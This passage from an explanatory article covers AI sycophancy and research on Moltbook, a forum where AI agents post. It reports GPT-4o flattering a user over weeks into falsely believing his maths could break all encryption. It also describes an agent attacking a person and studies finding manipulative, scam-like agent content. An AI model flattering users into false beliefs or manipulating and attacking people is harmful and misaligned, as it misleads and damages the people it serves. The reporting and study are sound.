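The older version could flatter people too. In May 2025, after the rollback, a Canadian recruiter named Allan Brooks began discussing the number pi with GPT-4o. According to Understanding AI, the model called an early remark of his "incredibly insightful" and, over several weeks, encouraged him to believe, falsely, that his mathematical ideas could break all known encryption and make him rich. This may have happened because the model drifted from its default persona over the long conversation, but that is hard to establish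 from a single case.

Many users valued the warmth. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, people complained that the new model was cold, and some described the change as losing a friend. Within days the company restored the old model for paying subscribers. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, when by its count only 0.1% of users were choosing it on a given day, and some of them protested again. People who protest are not a representative sample of users, but their attachment suggests that the thumbs-up ratings had measured a real preference. However, training a model to be warmer can make it less accurate.

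### Moltbook

Unlike the individual incidents, Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that opened in January 2026, provides millions of posts to count. It copies Reddit's design, with topic communities, votes and threaded comments. People register an agent and usually give it a personality file. The agent then checks the site on a schedule and posts without anyone approving each message. MJ Rathbun had spent time there before the attack on Shambaugh, according to its operator.

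*Social Simulacra in the Wild* (Goyal, Pal and colleagues, 2026) compared 73,899 posts and comments on Moltbook with 189,838 on Reddit. They came from the same two weeks, soon after Moltbook's launch, and from five pairs of communities with matching names, on subjects from philosophy to venting. The team counted words from standard lists for different emotions.

| Share of all words | Moltbook posts | Reddit posts | Moltbook comments | Reddit comments |
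|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.2% | 0.9% | 0.2% | 1.0% |
| Sadness | 0.2% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| All negative emotion | 1.0% | 2.9% | 1.0% | 2.3% |
| Positive emotion | 3.2% | 4.6% | 4.3% | 5.3% |
| Social words | 5.6% | 8.1% | 6.2% | 8.7% |

Agents on Moltbook used about a fifth as many angry words as people on Reddit did, but they also used fewer positive ones. Moltbook comments had 4.3 positive words for every negative one, compared with 2.3 on Reddit, but Moltbook's language was less emotional overall. The difference was greatest in the community for personal troubles, where people on Reddit look for sympathy. Agents trained to be pleasant assistants had reproduced the layout of a support forum without much of its feeling. Word lists can't detect bait or sarcasm, so these figures don't measure trolling.

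Quarrels also seem to spread less among AI agents than among people. In *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks*, Ben chaabane, Herath and Shrestha (2026) analysed almost 2.9 million posts and 1.5 million comments. Negative posts drew many more replies than other posts, but most of the replies were neutral, and the researchers found little evidence that negativity carried over from one day to the next. In the human experiments, by contrast, hostile comments made the next person's comment more hostile.

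*Form Without Function* (2026) seems to contradict this mild picture. It classed 27.6% of Moltbook's content (688,418 items) as toxic, manipulative or malicious. Much of the disagreement probably comes from the definition. The malicious share was highest in discussions of economics, at 48%, which suggests scams or spam more than insults, and a fraudulent offer can be polite. The ten worst accounts produced a fifth of the harmful items. They received 80,291 upvotes and only 218 downvotes, so votes did almost nothing to discourage them.

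A few accounts also write much of the ordinary content. In the sample Goyal's team studied, the most active 1% of agents, about 50 accounts, wrote 47.7% of everything, compared with 13.5% for the top 1% on Reddit. Changing a few personality files could therefore alter the tone of the whole site.

People write those files, and it is uncertain how much else on the site comes from people. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026), another comparison with Reddit, reports that its researchers generally could not see which models, prompts or tools the accounts used. Goyal and colleagues cite work by Li, who found that only a minority of active agents were truly autonomous. *When Agents Talk* (2026) cites the same work for the view that people directed the site's widely noticed hostility to humans. Shambaugh mentions an early estimate from Tsinghua University that people posing as bots accounted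 for 54% of activity, but adds that this might include people who merely prompted their agents. If people prompted the site's most alarming posts, those posts show that models will write such things on request, which was already clear.

Human operators probably don't explain the mildness, though. In *AI-human hybrid conversations*, a study from November, Chakraborty, You and Banerjee (2026) simulated discussions in which they controlled every agent. Starting from real Reddit threads on subjects such as gaming and relationships, the agents wrote replies that were more positive and much less toxic than the human ones, whether they were generic or had personas based on real Reddit users. Moltbook was milder still. The simulated agents' comments were also much more alike in content. The average similarity between two comments was 0.54 for generic agents and 0.46 for those with personas, compared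 with 0.23 for people.
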